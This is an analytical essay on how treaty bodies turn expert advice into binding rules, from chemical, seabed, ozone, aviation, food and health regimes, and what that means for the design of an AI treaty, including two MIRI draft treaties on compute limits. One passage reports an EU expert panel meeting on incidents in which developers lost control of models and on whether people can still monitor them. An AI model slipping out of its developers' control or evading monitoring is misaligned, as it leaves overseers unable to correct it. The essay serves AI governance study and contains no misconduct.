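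Chrysotile, or white asbestos, shows how a few states can block technical advice. The committee recommended it for listing in February 2005. The conference agreed in 2006 that it met the criteria, but seven states, including Canada, Russia and India, blocked the listing, citing either scientific uncertainty or the material's usefulness. The subject returned at every conference up to 2023, according to the Rotterdam Convention secretariat's record, *Chrysotile asbestos*. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that many states supported the listing at the latest conference, in 2025, and six opposed it. Those six, less than 4 percent of the convention's 167 parties, prevailed at what was the tenth conference to consider the question. The conference put it on the agenda of its next meeting, due in 2027.

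Chrysotile is one of several recommended chemicals that states have failed to list. The 2025 conference listed two pesticides but failed to agree on eight other recommended chemicals, according to an EU document published by the Austrian Parliament. Russia opposed even a listing for exchanging information about one of the eight, chlorpyrifos, days after states had agreed to eliminate it under the Stockholm Convention.

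This comes close to a controlled comparison, with the same chemical at the same two-week meeting and largely the same governments. But the conventions differed in more than their voting rules, since states could also bargain over exemptions and opt out under the Stockholm Convention. Some governments also complained that private certification schemes treat a Rotterdam listing as a ban and refuse to certify their farmers' produce. Observers at the meeting doubted this, saying the main schemes had already classed the chemicals as hazardous. Whatever the objectors' motives, the consensus rule still explains why so few of them were enough to block a listing.

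Supporters of the blocked listings tried to change the rule in 2023. Their proposal, described in a Rotterdam Convention brochure (2023), would have created a second list for chemicals that the committee had recommended but the conference could not agree on. States that ratified the change could have added chemicals to this list by a three-quarters vote. The proposal also needed three-quarters of the votes to pass, and it narrowly failed. In 2025 Brazil argued that the committee was the problem because it relied on national regulatory decisions that "clearly lack in quality". That may be a fair criticism of some recommendations, but it cannot explain the chrysotile deadlock, because the conference itself accepted that chrysotile met the criteria.

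A Rotterdam listing takes effect for all parties on a fixed date, with no opt-out, so the consensus rule protects governments from being bound to a listing against their will. The Stockholm Convention protects them by letting them opt out of a listing after losing the vote. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer offers neither protection for some of its controls, which a large enough majority can tighten for everyone. AI treaty drafters who want expert advice to lead to action will have to either let states opt out of decisions or get them to accept being bound by a majority vote.

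### An alert that calls for a response

The EU's AI Act lets experts raise a danger without being asked. Under Article 90, its scientific panel may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. It may do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must describe the relevant facts and explain the panel's reasons.

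The Commission then informs the AI Board, where the EU's member states sit, and "may exercise the powers" that the Act gives it to assess the matter. It can demand documents from the company, evaluate the model and, if necessary, request that the company restrict or withdraw it. The word "may" gives the Commission discretion over whether to use these powers. An EU authority has a general duty to examine relevant facts carefully, so the Commission could hardly leave an alert unread, but Article 90 sets no deadline for a response and does not require the Commission to explain a decision to do nothing. The Commission can also start an investigation on its own initiative.

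An alert has less legal force than a refusal by the Stockholm committee, which stops a proposal until states intervene. But an alert can come earlier, because the AI panel can act as soon as its members see the evidence. The Stockholm committee has to wait for a government to propose a chemical, and governments may have their own reasons not to.

The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the new panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. They serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, and no country may have more than three. At least 80 percent must come from the EU and its partner countries in the European Free Trade Association and European Economic Area, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland is the chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium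 is the vice-chair. The other members include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI.

On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. It also discussed whether people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones. On its page about the panel, updated on 5 November, the European Commission mentions the meeting but no qualified alert. Article 90 doesn't require the panel to publish its alerts, so it could have issued one confidentially. But there is no public evidence yet of how the Commission would treat an alert it found unwelcome.

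### A recommendation that stands unless states reject it

The International Seabed Authority's Legal and Technical Commission examines plans of work from companies and states that want to explore or mine the ocean floor beyond national waters. The Authority's 36-member Council elects the Commission, which has 41 seats. If the Commission recommends approving a plan, the Council must approve it "unless by a two-thirds majority of its members present and voting" it decides otherwise. The rule is in Section 3, paragraph 11, of the annex to the Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (1994). If the Council does not decide within 60 days, or a longer period that it sets, the plan counts as approved.

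The same paragraph also requires a majority for rejection in each of the Council's chambers, which are groups of states with similar interests, and this is harder to achieve than the two-thirds vote. Three of these chambers have only four members each, representing major consumers of the minerals, major investors in seabed mining and major exporters. If all four members of a chamber vote, three must support rejection. Two states in one chamber can therefore block the rejection of a recommended plan even if the other 34 members want to reject it, and those two could be the states with the most money invested in mining.

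The Commission can adopt a recommendation by a simple majority of the members present and voting. The International Seabed Authority (2026) reported that 33 members took part in the Commission's meetings in February and March, so 17 votes would be enough at that attendance. In the extreme case, 17 experts and two governments could approve a mining plan against the wishes of 34 governments. This is unlikely because the Authority's organs prefer consensus, but everyone negotiating over a plan knows that these voting rules would apply if consensus failed.

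Only a favourable recommendation has this protection. If the Commission advises against a plan or makes no recommendation, the Council may still approve it under its ordinary rule, which requires a two-thirds majority and no majority against it in any chamber. A reasonable argument for treating applicants this way is that a company that has spent years meeting published requirements should not lose its permit because a coalition of governments has changed its mind about mining.

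That argument assumes that the requirements exist. The Authority has rules for exploration, but in July 2026 its members were still negotiating the rules for commercial mining. Under the 1994 agreement, if the Council misses a two-year deadline for completing them, it must "consider and provisionally approve" a pending mining plan on the basis of the treaty and any provisional rules. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2023), a non-profit observer at the Authority's meetings, warned that the rejection rule could force approval even if the vast majority of Council members were opposed. It discussed proposals for the Council to instruct the Commission to report on such a plan without recommending approval or rejection, so that the ordinary voting rule would apply. This solution depends on the Council agreeing to the instruction before the Commission makes a recommendation.

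Germany and environmental groups have questioned the Legal and Technical Commission's closed meetings, according to a report in *The Guardian* cited by *International Seabed Authority*, a copy of a Wikipedia article on exl.pages.dev. Some secrecy is hard to avoid when applicants submit commercial data. But if the Council has 60 days to gather a two-thirds majority against a recommendation, its members need to know how the experts reached it. The treaty also provides for a separate Economic Planning Commission to advise on matters such as the effect of mining on mineral markets. The Pacific news service PINA reports that this body does not yet function and that the Legal and Technical Commission does its work.

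A Council decision in July 2026 shows how states can follow advice while limiting what it commits them to. The Commission had recommended extending three exploration contracts. One belonged to Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), which was under inquiry for possible breaches of its obligations and in litigation with the Authority before an international tribunal. Greenpeace said that data gathered under NORI's contract had helped a related company apply to the United States for permission to mine outside the Authority's rules. The Council granted all three extensions, but many members stated that their approval did not prejudge the inquiry, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). The decision did not test the rejection rule, which covers recommendations to approve a plan of work.

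Drafters who copied the seabed rule into an AI treaty would have to decide which recommendations to protect. The Authority protects advice to approve an activity, and doing the same in an AI treaty would favour the release of models. The treaty could instead protect advice to restrict a model, so that a recommended limit took effect while governments were still debating it. Drafters who fear a dangerous release more than a delayed product should prefer the second design, provided companies can quickly challenge mistakes.

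### One vote under five rules

The effect of the voting rule is easiest to see if the votes stay the same. Suppose an AI organization applies its safety rules to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Its experts propose lowering this threshold, which would bring more models under the rules. In a council of 30 states, 12 vote for the proposal, 15 vote against it and three abstain. Under the treaty, only members present and voting count, so the total is 27.

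| Rule | Needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption by consensus | No formal objection | Fails, because 15 states object |
| Adoption by simple majority | 14 votes in favour | Fails with 12 |
| Adoption by two-thirds | 18 votes in favour | Fails with 12 |
| In force unless two-thirds reject it | 18 votes against | Stands, because only 15 reject it |
| In force unless a simple majority rejects it | 14 votes against | Falls, because 15 reject it |

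When rejection needs two-thirds of the votes cast, the 12 supporters win even though 15 states oppose them. They would still win if all three abstaining states joined the opponents, because rejection would need 20 of the 30 votes and get only 18. If the opponents stayed at 15, the proposal would survive with eight supporters, since 15 out of 23 is about 65 percent, but not with seven.

The proposal would survive a 13–13 tie, a lack of quorum, or the council's failure to meet if it stood unless a simple majority rejected it. In any of these cases, it would not pass if it needed a simple majority to adopt it. A simple-majority rejection rule would therefore prevent the delays that absent or undecided governments cause, while still letting a majority of voting members stop a change they dislike.

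How votes are counted can matter as much as the fraction required. If the treaty required a majority of all 30 members to reject the proposal, the opponents would need 16 votes, so their 15 would no longer be enough. The three abstentions would in practice help the experts.

### Reasons for departing from advice

A treaty can leave the council free to reject advice and still require it to explain why. The whaling commission had no such duty in 1993, when it met in Kyoto and declined to adopt a method for calculating catch limits that its Scientific Committee had unanimously recommended. The committee had developed the method after the commission halted commercial whaling in the 1980s. The method used estimates of whale numbers and records of past catches, and it was cautious, giving lower limits when the estimates were uncertain. Philip Hammond, a marine mammal scientist, resigned as the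 committee's chairman and asked in his resignation letter what the point was of having a scientific committee if its unanimous recommendations were "treated with such contempt".

The commission accepted the method the following year but has never used it to set limits for commercial whaling. Many of its members opposed the hunt on ethical grounds, or doubted that whalers would keep to any limit. Governments may legitimately hold either view, and a scientific committee has no special authority over the ethical one. A duty to give reasons would have required the commission to say whether it disputed the calculations or accepted them and objected to whaling anyway. The scientists could then have improved the calculations if those were in dispute, or known that more research was pointless if they were not.

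The whaling convention requires that changes to its catch rules "shall be based on scientific findings". A commission that refuses to make changes doesn't have to produce findings, so the clause didn't help Hammond's committee. The 2014 judgment against Japan doesn't settle what the commission owed its scientists either, since it concerned one member's obligations regarding the commission's recommendations.

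EU law has a stricter version of the duty. In the *Pfizer* case, EU ministers had banned an antibiotic as an additive in animal feed, although a scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health. An EU court upheld the ban in 2002, but held that an institution that disregards such an opinion must give reasons of a scientific level at least equal to the opinion's. The ministers could still decide against the advice, but they needed other evidence to support their decision, and a court could check whether they had it.

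A council of states would find it harder to explain its decision. In the 30-member council, eight of the 15 opponents might doubt the experts' measurements, while the other seven accept them but worry about the cost to their software industries. Neither group is a majority of the council, so the council has no single reason for its decision. Diplomats asked to write one afterwards would probably write something vague. It would be more honest for each opposing government to state its own reason before the vote and for the secretariat to publish the statements together.

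Governments can still give reasons that nobody is able to test. At the Rotterdam meeting in 2025, states that blocked several listings said, against the committee's advice, that the chemicals didn't meet the treaty's criteria. Saying so was enough, because no court or other body had to decide whether they were right, and the consensus rule let their objection stand either way. A duty to give reasons has more effect when the objectors also need a majority, since a weak explanation may then lose them votes. The duty should also cover inaction. Otherwise, a council could avoid explaining itself by never putting the proposal to a vote.

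## Updating technical rules and acting in an emergency

A duty to explain inaction matters most for numerical rules, because these can lose their effect while a council does nothing. An AI treaty might limit the computation used to train a model or the size of an unmonitored cluster of chips, or set a pass mark on a safety test. Engineers can make any of these figures obsolete within a few years. Some treaties let states revise technical figures without a new round of ratification, and a few let a single official act before the states meet.

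### Why numerical limits go out of date

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Regulators like this measure because a company can estimate it before training starts. Limiting what the finished model can do would serve the purpose better, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities in advance. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone.

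Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 100, the gap between the draft's two limits, in a little over four years (3^4.2 ≈ 100). A company could then train a model about as capable as one at the treaty's original threshold for a ban, without asking for approval. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, partly to prevent this.

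Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite another estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. That single invention equaled nearly two years of average progress, and a committee with a fixed yearly review could miss most of it.

The EU's AI Act shows how quickly a fixed threshold can come to cover many more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The first model above that level was GPT-4, released in 2023, and by 2025 there were about 30, according to an estimate in MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty. The Act allows the European Commission to change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

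When experts revise one limit, they often have to revise another. The MIRI draft leaves clusters unmonitored if they have no more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, the draft's upper limit. If the organization lowered the upper limit to 10²³, the same cluster could reach it in about 73 days, so the organization would probably have to lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters too.

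Test scores have a different weakness, because they depend on how testers use the model. Someone may find a way to write instructions that makes an old model much better at a dangerous task. A model that passed its safety test in spring could then fail the same test in autumn, even though its developer had not changed the model.

### Changing an annex without ratifying the treaty again

States usually have to ratify a change to a treaty's main text, as they ratified the treaty itself. Drafters avoid this for technical details by putting them in an annex that is easier to change. Many annexes use tacit acceptance, under which states accept a change by not objecting before a deadline. Depending on the treaty, the change either takes effect unless enough states object, or binds each state that does not object.

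Shipping law shows why governments adopted the idea. Under the 1960 convention on safety at sea, an amendment needed explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. None of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 reached that threshold, mostly because governments were slow to respond rather than opposed. Under the 1974 convention, which replaced the 1960 one, most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that together own at least half of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage. *Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin, 2023) cites figures showing that states had amended the 1974 convention 58 times by 2021.

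Bélanger and Morin found 491 amendment procedures in 691 environmental treaties and sorted them by how much control each procedure leaves to an individual state.

| What an objecting state can do | Share of procedures | Average amendments per treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Block the change for everyone | 34% | 0.87 |
| Block its adoption, or let it pass and stay out | 20% | 0.62 |
| Stay out, but not block it | 39% | 2.75 |
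| Accept it or leave the treaty | 6% | 1.40 |

Treaties without an amendment procedure averaged only 0.10 amendments. We can't conclude from these figures that an easy procedure causes more amendments, since negotiators who expect many changes have a reason to choose an easy one. The procedures indicate what governments are usually willing to sign. Of the 163 that apply only to annexes, 53 percent let a majority adopt a change while objecting states stay out of it. Only 16 of all 491 procedures could bind a state that objects and remains in the treaty, and most of those cover minor matters.

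If states can stay out of a rule change, members end up with different obligations. Of 20 chemicals added to the Stockholm Convention, Australia had accepted none, India eight and China 11 when Bélanger and Morin checked. The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, wanted to avoid such a "two-tiered" regime. According to an analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a state can block a formal amendment at the conference that considers it, but an amendment that passes binds every state, including those that did not attend. A simpler process is used to change listed technical parts of the treaty.

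Bélanger and Morin also found that the United States and Russia more often belong to treaties that give every member a veto. China more often belongs to treaties that let a majority act and objectors opt out, partly because it tends to join large agreements. This pattern suggests that an AI treaty with an easy amendment procedure might have trouble attracting the United States, where some of the most important companies to regulate are based.

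### Ozone: a majority that binds everyone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties must reassess the limits at least every four years, using reports from panels of experts that they convene at least a year beforehand. One panel covers atmospheric science, another the effects on health and the environment, and a third the available substitutes and their cost. The third panel is particularly useful to negotiators because it tells them what industry could achieve and by when.

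The parties may then "adjust" the limits. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it, and the parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by two-thirds of the parties present and voting, according to the text published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme. The two-thirds must include a majority of the developing countries that qualify for special treatment and a majority of the other parties. The adjustment binds all parties and normally takes effect six months after the UN formally notifies them.

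Suppose 100 developing countries and 50 other parties vote. The developing countries could supply the required two-thirds by themselves, but the proposal would fail unless at least 26 of the others also supported it. Under the original rule, the two-thirds had to represent at least half of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals, as an earlier text on UNEP's site shows. The parties replaced that test with the double majority in the London Amendment of 1990. An AI treaty that weighted votes by computing power would resemble the original rule and could give one or two states a veto. A double majority would protect states with large AI industries as a group without letting any one of them block a change.

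In practice, the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, although the voting rule probably influences the talks, as it does at the International Seabed Authority. A party that can't accept an adjustment would have to leave the protocol.

Governments accepted such a strong rule for a narrow subject. An adjustment can tighten the schedule for a chemical that the protocol already covers, but adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The 2016 decision to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, therefore required an amendment. Under a similar rule, an AI organization could lower an existing limit on training compute by adjustment, but would need an amendment to start limiting the compute a finished model uses to work on a problem. Scher and colleagues see the growing use of such compute as an early sign that limits on training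 may become less effective.

Adjustments are fast by the standards of treaty law. The parties adopted one set on 7 December 1995, and it took effect for all of them on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a compute limit would become about half as strict in those eight months. The six months' notice before the meeting would add to the delay.

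### Aviation: a standard that states may depart from

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for matters such as pilot licences and air traffic control in annexes to the 1944 Chicago Convention. Specialists from governments and industry draft most of the technical standards. The Air Navigation Commission, a body of 19 aviation experts, reviews each draft, sends it to states and industry for comment, and then recommends a final text to the ICAO Council, as Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard* describes. The Commission is responsible for 17 of the 19 annexes and normally holds three nine-week sessions a year, according to *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels* by IFATCA, the air traffic controllers' federation.

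The Council has 36 member states, and adopting a standard takes two-thirds of them, or 24 votes. Under Article 90 of the convention, the standard then goes to all 193 members and takes effect after at least three months unless a majority of them, at least 97, register their disapproval. Bolt Flight's *Icao Amendment Process*, an industry guide, reports that a majority has never done so.

A government that can't block a standard can still depart from it. Under Article 38, a state that finds it impracticable to comply, or considers a different rule necessary, must notify ICAO, which then informs the other members. For an amendment to a standard, the state has 60 days from adoption to give notice. States have no such freedom over the high seas, where the convention makes ICAO's rules apply.

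States have good reasons to follow the standards anyway. Article 33 obliges them to recognize each other's certificates for aircraft and crew, but only if the requirements behind those certificates meet ICAO's minimum. If a state licenses pilots on easier terms, other countries may refuse to let them fly in. Those countries can protect themselves this way because they know the state's rules differ.

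For AI, this would work better for some rules than for others. If a state notified weaker rules on how companies document their models, other states could refuse to let those models into hospitals or banks. But they could do little about a state that notified a higher limit on dangerous training. Once a model exists, its developer can publish it online or a thief can copy it, and refusing to buy it would not protect anyone from its misuse.

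Aviation also shows that avoiding ratification doesn't make a procedure fast. A new standard typically takes about two years from proposal to adoption, according to ICAO. By then, a compute limit would allow models that would have needed nine times as much computation when the experts began work. Most of the two years goes into drafting, comment and review, when outsiders also contribute what they know. An AI organization could shorten these stages for a change to a single number, as ICAO sometimes does for urgent proposals, and keep the full procedure for new kinds of rules.

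### Food: voluntary standards with consequences for trade

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food and health agencies set up in 1963, adopts voluntary international food standards. For veterinary drugs, an expert committee first estimates how much of a drug a person could eat every day for life without appreciable harm and recommends maximum residue levels in meat. Member states then decide whether to adopt those levels, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a simple majority of votes cast.

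These standards became more important in 1995, when the World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary measures took effect. The agreement requires WTO members to base their food safety rules on international standards where they exist, and names Codex as the source. A rule that conforms to a Codex standard is presumed lawful. A member may set a stricter rule, but it needs a scientific justification that it can defend if an exporting country brings a complaint.

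The EU lost a WTO case over its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. Codex had adopted standards for several of the hormones in 1995 by 33 votes to 29. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges held that the WTO agreement did not make Codex standards binding in themselves, but they ruled against the ban because the EU had not based it on an adequate risk assessment. The EU kept the ban, and the WTO authorized the United States and Canada to impose retaliatory tariffs.

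Aware of these consequences, states fought for years over ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle grow leaner. The expert committee had concluded that low residues were safe. The United States wanted Codex to adopt the recommended limits, while the EU and China, which both banned the additive, opposed them. In July 2012 the Commission adopted the limits by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions, so the vote would have been tied if one state in favor had voted against.

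Supporters could argue that the experts had answered the question put to them and that a few importers should not be able to suppress the answer. Opponents objected that the human evidence was thin, since the main study had involved only six men. Many of them also objected to using drugs to speed up growth at all. As in the whaling dispute, more research could answer only the first objection, and a single vote on residue limits could not separate the two.

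The EU kept its ban after the vote, so the new standard did not settle the policy dispute, but anyone defending a ban before the WTO would now have to justify departing from an international standard. A two-vote margin is a weak basis for imposing that burden. Codex could adopt the standard by such a narrow margin because its majority rule predates the effect its standards now have on trade.

An AI organization might acquire similar influence without planning to. Another WTO agreement, on technical barriers to trade, requires members to base their product regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. Even a voluntary AI testing standard could therefore become evidence in a dispute over imported medical devices or cars. If the organization's drafters want its standards to remain advisory, they should consider which other treaties might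 give those standards legal effect. They should also require broad support for any standard likely to be used that way.

### Health: one official decides after hearing the experts

Even a fast standard-setting procedure takes months, which is too long for an emergency. The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every state, let one person, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), decide whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". The Director-General must first convene an Emergency Committee of outside experts, which advises on whether there is an emergency and what states should do. The Director-General must consider this advice, along with the scientific evidence, information from the affected country and the risk of international spread, but makes the final decision.

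In June 2022 the committee advised that the spread of mpox, a viral disease, was not yet such an emergency. WHO had by then received reports of about 3,000 cases from 47 countries. A month later there were more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories, and the committee met again without reaching consensus. Nine members opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it, but the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one on 23 July.

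WHO published the arguments on both sides. Members who opposed the declaration noted that most cases were among men who have sex with men and that few patients had become severely ill, and some feared that it would increase stigma. Supporters pointed to the rapid growth in cases and the chance to stop the virus from establishing itself in new populations. The two sides disagreed partly about what counts as an emergency. A rule requiring a majority of the committee would have blocked the declaration.

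Governments can tolerate one official having this much discretion because its legal effect is small. A declaration allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations on matters such as vaccination and travel, but these do not bind states. They expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. The declaration still influences budgets and public attention.

The health regulations have since changed through tacit acceptance. WHO's members adopted amendments in June 2024, which took effect in September 2025 for most states that had not rejected them by that July. The United States rejected them. The amendments created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. The Director-General also decides, after hearing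 the committee, whether an outbreak has reached this level, and the recommendations remain non-binding.

### The September 2025 MIRI draft: a council that votes

MIRI's two draft treaties would give one official much more power than WHO's Director-General has, because the official's emergency changes would bind states. The first, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared in September 2025 on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers. The draft is presented as an illustration and says it was not written by experts in international law. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all member states, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat.

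The council would have 15 members. Five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France), and the conference would elect the other ten for two-year terms. The secretariat, led by a Director-General, would propose changes to technical definitions and safeguards. Under *Article III*, the council would try to reach consensus for 24 hours and then decide by a majority of those present and voting. The quorum would be ten, so six votes could be enough to approve a change.

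If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the compute limits, the size of cluster that the treaty covers or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. At the rate of progress described earlier, training becomes about 9 percent more efficient in 30 days, so a new compute limit would still have roughly its original effect when the council reviewed it.

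This draft's procedure is far faster than those for ozone or aviation, and no state could hold up a change alone. But a government with no council seat could come under a stricter limit it had never voted on, and even the United States or China could lose a vote about its own companies. The draft gives them no equivalent of aviation's Article 38. A state wanting to leave would have to give a year's notice and remove its large clusters of AI chips from its territory or make them unusable. Those terms make sense if one defector could endanger everyone, but they would make governments very cautious about joining.

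The draft does not fully settle who can change which provisions. Article III lets the conference revise annexes on the council's recommendation, whereas Article XIV lets the secretariat change definitions with a majority vote of the council. If the compute limits were in an annex, either procedure might apply. Amendments to the main text would need acceptance by all parties, but an amendment recommended by the council would pass unless a party rejected it within 90 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a similar deadline for objections to administrative and technical changes. Applying this procedure to the main text could bind a state to a fundamental change because its foreign ministry had missed the deadline, perhaps before its parliament had considered the amendment.

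### The November 2025 MIRI draft: two states with vetoes

Scher and colleagues' draft, published two months later, replaces the large council with one made up of the United States and China. More states could join later. The council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which would do the work of the earlier draft's secretariat. There would be no conference with powers over the budget or policy. Other parties could attend a review conference every three years, and the council could choose parties to take part in some of its discussions.

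The draft's articles differ on how an ordinary update would take effect. Under Article III, the technical body would "propose" changes to definitions and safeguards, which suggests that nothing changes until the council agrees. Under Article XIV, the body "may change" them, subject to the council's veto, so a change would stand if neither government objected. MIRI's later summary supports the second reading, as does the draft's commentary, which cites rapid decisions as an advantage of the structure. However, the draft sets no deadline for a veto, so a company could redesign a training run to fit a new limit and then see one of the two governments veto that limit.

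The emergency power covers the same subjects as in the September draft, and changes made under it also last 30 days, but extending one would require both governments' approval. Oddly, on the second reading of the ordinary procedure, this would make an emergency change harder to keep in force than an ordinary one, which would last unless somebody vetoed it. A Director-General who wanted a lower limit to last could also issue it as an ordinary change. It is unclear whether the United States or China could veto an emergency change before the 30 days were over.

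| | WHO | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the official's decision | Recommendations | Binding limits | Binding limits |
| Outside expert committee required first | Yes | No | No |
| First expiry | Three months | 30 days | 30 days |
| Who can extend it | The Director-General | A majority of the council | The US and China together |

Scher and colleagues argue that involving fewer governments makes the agreement more responsive, and that the arrangement reflects who leads in AI. They are probably right that neither power would accept a body in which others could outvote it. But the arrangement disadvantages the other parties, because the two governments could agree to amend the main text without a vote by anyone else. Bélanger and Morin describe a milder precedent, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Its amendments can bind states that did not support them,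 and each of the original nuclear powers has a veto. However, amending that treaty also takes a majority of all its parties, a protection that the November draft lacks.

The paper also defends the consensus rule as a safeguard against pressure to relax the limits. The rule would be one if the main danger were a council that wanted to raise them, but a limit on compute becomes weaker every year it stays the same, unless the ban on research stops progress altogether. A government that preferred looser rules could therefore veto each reduction and wait. Under the September draft, it would need enough allies to prevent a majority.

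Both drafts rely on technical staff inside the organization, who would test models and use the results to suggest new limits. Neither draft requires the Director-General to hear independent experts before an emergency change, as the WHO's Director-General must. Requiring the Director-General to consult a small standing committee within a day or two, and to publish its advice when security allows, would add little delay. Article III of each draft also does not forbid the Director-General from reissuing the same change on the thirty-first day, and doing so would make the expiry date almost meaningless.

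The expiry date favours companies that want to go ahead, because the looser limit returns if the council deadlocks. That protects states from an official who overreacts, but if the experts were right about the danger, training could resume on day 31 while governments were still arguing. A treaty could instead keep an emergency limit in force until the council voted on it, and require the council to meet within the 30 days. Governments would then have to reject the limit openly to end it, but one official could impose a rule that lasted as long as they failed to decide.

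## What makes an expert body independent

Requiring an official to consult experts before making an emergency decision achieves little if the official can pick experts who will agree. An expert body is independent to the extent that people with a stake in its findings cannot determine them. Independence depends on several separate rules, some of which may protect a body well while others leave it exposed.

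### The parts of independence

The power to nominate experts can matter more than the power to appoint them. If a secretariat proposes 40 names for 40 seats and the states can only accept or reject the whole list, the secretariat has in effect chosen the experts. It has the same agenda control as a committee whose proposals a council cannot amend.

Members of expert bodies usually serve in a personal capacity, so they may not take instructions from a government or employer. This protects experts who want to resist pressure, but it does little to make experts independent if they expect to need their employer's goodwill later. Short, renewable terms create a similar problem because they give experts a reason not to offend whoever decides on renewal, which a single long term removes.

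A government that pays for a body's work can threaten to stop paying. Whoever controls the agenda can keep an awkward subject off it. The head of the chemical weapons organization, for example, could do this by never asking the advisory board about the subject. Whoever approves the final text has the most direct control, because they can remove a finding after the experts have reached it.

Independence is different from both expertise and geographical balance. A retired judge might have no ties to any AI company but be unable to tell whether a safety test works, while a company's chief scientist might understand the test but not be independent of the company. A committee with members from every region would be geographically balanced even if all of them took orders from their governments.

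In practice, independence, expertise and national balance conflict. AI companies hold much of the knowledge about the most capable models, so a body that excludes their staff becomes more independent but less well informed. A limit on members from any one country keeps out some highly qualified people from the countries with the most AI researchers. If a country's leading specialists mostly work for the state, a body that wants a member from there may have to accept one with government ties.

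### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created without a vote on 26 August 2025, had to deal with all these conflicts. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025, resolution 79/325) gives the panel 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They must produce one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, and may add shorter "thematic briefs". The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so in it the panel can describe a danger and the evidence on possible remedies but cannot tell governments which one to adopt.

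More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through an open call in autumn 2025, according to the panel's *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications, and the Secretary-General recommended 40 people. Under the resolution, no more than two could have the same nationality or affiliation, and none could be a UN employee. The Secretary-General also had to weigh expertise, range of disciplines, and geographical and gender balance, and give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by governments.

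The General Assembly appointed all 40 members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to two, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), a report from the UN's information centre for Western Europe. The United States, which had asked for the vote, opposed the list along with Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine objected to only one member, whom Russia had nominated, but the Assembly voted on the list as a whole.

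Geographical balance became more prominent during the negotiations. The founding clause in one UN General Assembly draft from June 2025 did not mention it, but the draft dated 24 June added "with balanced geographic representation", and the resolution kept those words. The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. The panel's preliminary report (2026) cites estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15 percent. By those estimates, the two countries have about 90 percent of that computing power but 10 percent of the panel's seats. This distribution of seats is defensible because the panel must assess what AI does to schools, farms and labour markets, and people who know about those effects live all over the world.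 It would be hard to defend if the panel assessed only the most advanced models.

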